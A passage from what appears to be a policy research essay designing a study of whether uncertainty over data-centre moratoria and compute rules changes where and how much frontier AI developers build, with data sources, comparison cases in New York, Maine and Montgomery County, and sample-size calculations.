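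Permits are better for studying location, because each one has a date, a place and usually a size. Researchers should count only projects that have passed a costly step. In Texas, for example, most connection requests may never lead to a building, so a fall in requests could just mean fewer speculators. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that electricity planners use explicit milestones to separate exploratory inquiries from committed projects.

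Chip orders are useful for measuring the effect of national training or export rules, but much less useful for a local moratorium, because a developer can install the same chips in another state. Buyers may rush to order before an export rule takes effect, so researchers should track orders for at least a year afterwards.

Revised guidance is useful because any change is new information, since the previous figure already included everything the company had planned. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* supports using managers' statements about future spending. It uses a language model to score earnings calls for the changes in capital spending that managers expect, and the score predicts actual spending up to nine quarters ahead. But if a cloud company cuts 5 from its Texas plans and adds 8 elsewhere because of strong demand, its guidance will rise by 3 and won't show the Texas cut.

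None of these measures covers safety spending, so a researcher would need confidential budgets for that.

### One feasible study

The most promising study would combine data-centre pauses, which are numerous and have clear dates, with site records and developers' budgets. For each proposed pause, the researchers would record when legislators introduced it, when they voted and when it took effect or failed. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* already lists state bills with their size limits and status. Maine's governor vetoed one that would have paused data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Because that pause never took effect, any delay the bill caused must have come from developers anticipating it.

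New York offers an even better comparison. The legislature passed a moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold, but on 14 July 2026 the governor instead signed an order covering only sites above 50 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Sites between 20 and 50 megawatts therefore faced a possible moratorium until that day, when the order left them out. If developers slowed work on these sites before July and caught up afterwards, they were probably waiting for the outcome. If work slowed most after the legislature's vote, when the bill looked likely to become law, expected cost would explain the slowdown better than uncertainty.

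Local pauses allow comparisons within a single place. S&P Global reports that Montgomery County's 18-month moratorium applies only to projects that don't yet have building permits, so researchers could compare those projects with ones that do. Projects with permits are further along and would tend to progress faster anyway, so researchers would need to know how quickly each group moved before the county proposed the pause.

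The site records would show when each project paid for land, put up a grid deposit, received its permits and began construction. They would also identify the future tenant, so researchers could follow a developer's projects across states. A statistical agency that keeps individual answers confidential could collect the rest from about ten frontier developers every quarter: each developer's approved compute budget, the part not yet under contract, the candidate sites and the probability it assigns to each rule. The agency could send the three-scenario survey with the same request.

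The agency should also collect safety budgets under a fixed definition, with work specific to one rule listed separately. The researchers would study safety spending around changes to audit and reporting laws, because data-centre pauses provide little evidence about it.

The site comparison could be reasonably large, with perhaps 400 threatened sites and 400 similar ones elsewhere. Assuming 30% of unapproved sites normally reach their next milestone within six months, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 percentage points if the sites were independent. But sites facing the same pause tend to have similar outcomes. With ten sites per pause and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard error would be about 4.5 points. The study would then have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to about 17%, but would probably miss a fall to 27%.

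The researchers should publish in advance what they would accept as evidence against an effect. A difference that isn't statistically significant shouldn't be enough, because with 400 sites in each group, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. If they decided that a fall of less than 5 points didn't matter, they would need about 1,200 sites in each group for an estimate of zero to rule out anything larger.

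If a study of that size found that threatened sites kept pace with the others and didn't speed up after a veto, that would be strong evidence that uncertainty doesn't affect where and when developers build. Faster progress before a rule's deadline would also count as an effect, since uncertainty can hasten investment. An effect on total compute should show up in each developer's uncommitted budget. If that budget stayed the same as rules moved from unlikely to uncertain to settled, after allowing for revenue growth and the rules' expected burden, uncertainty probably wasn't changing how much compute the developer bought, even if it changed where the chips went.
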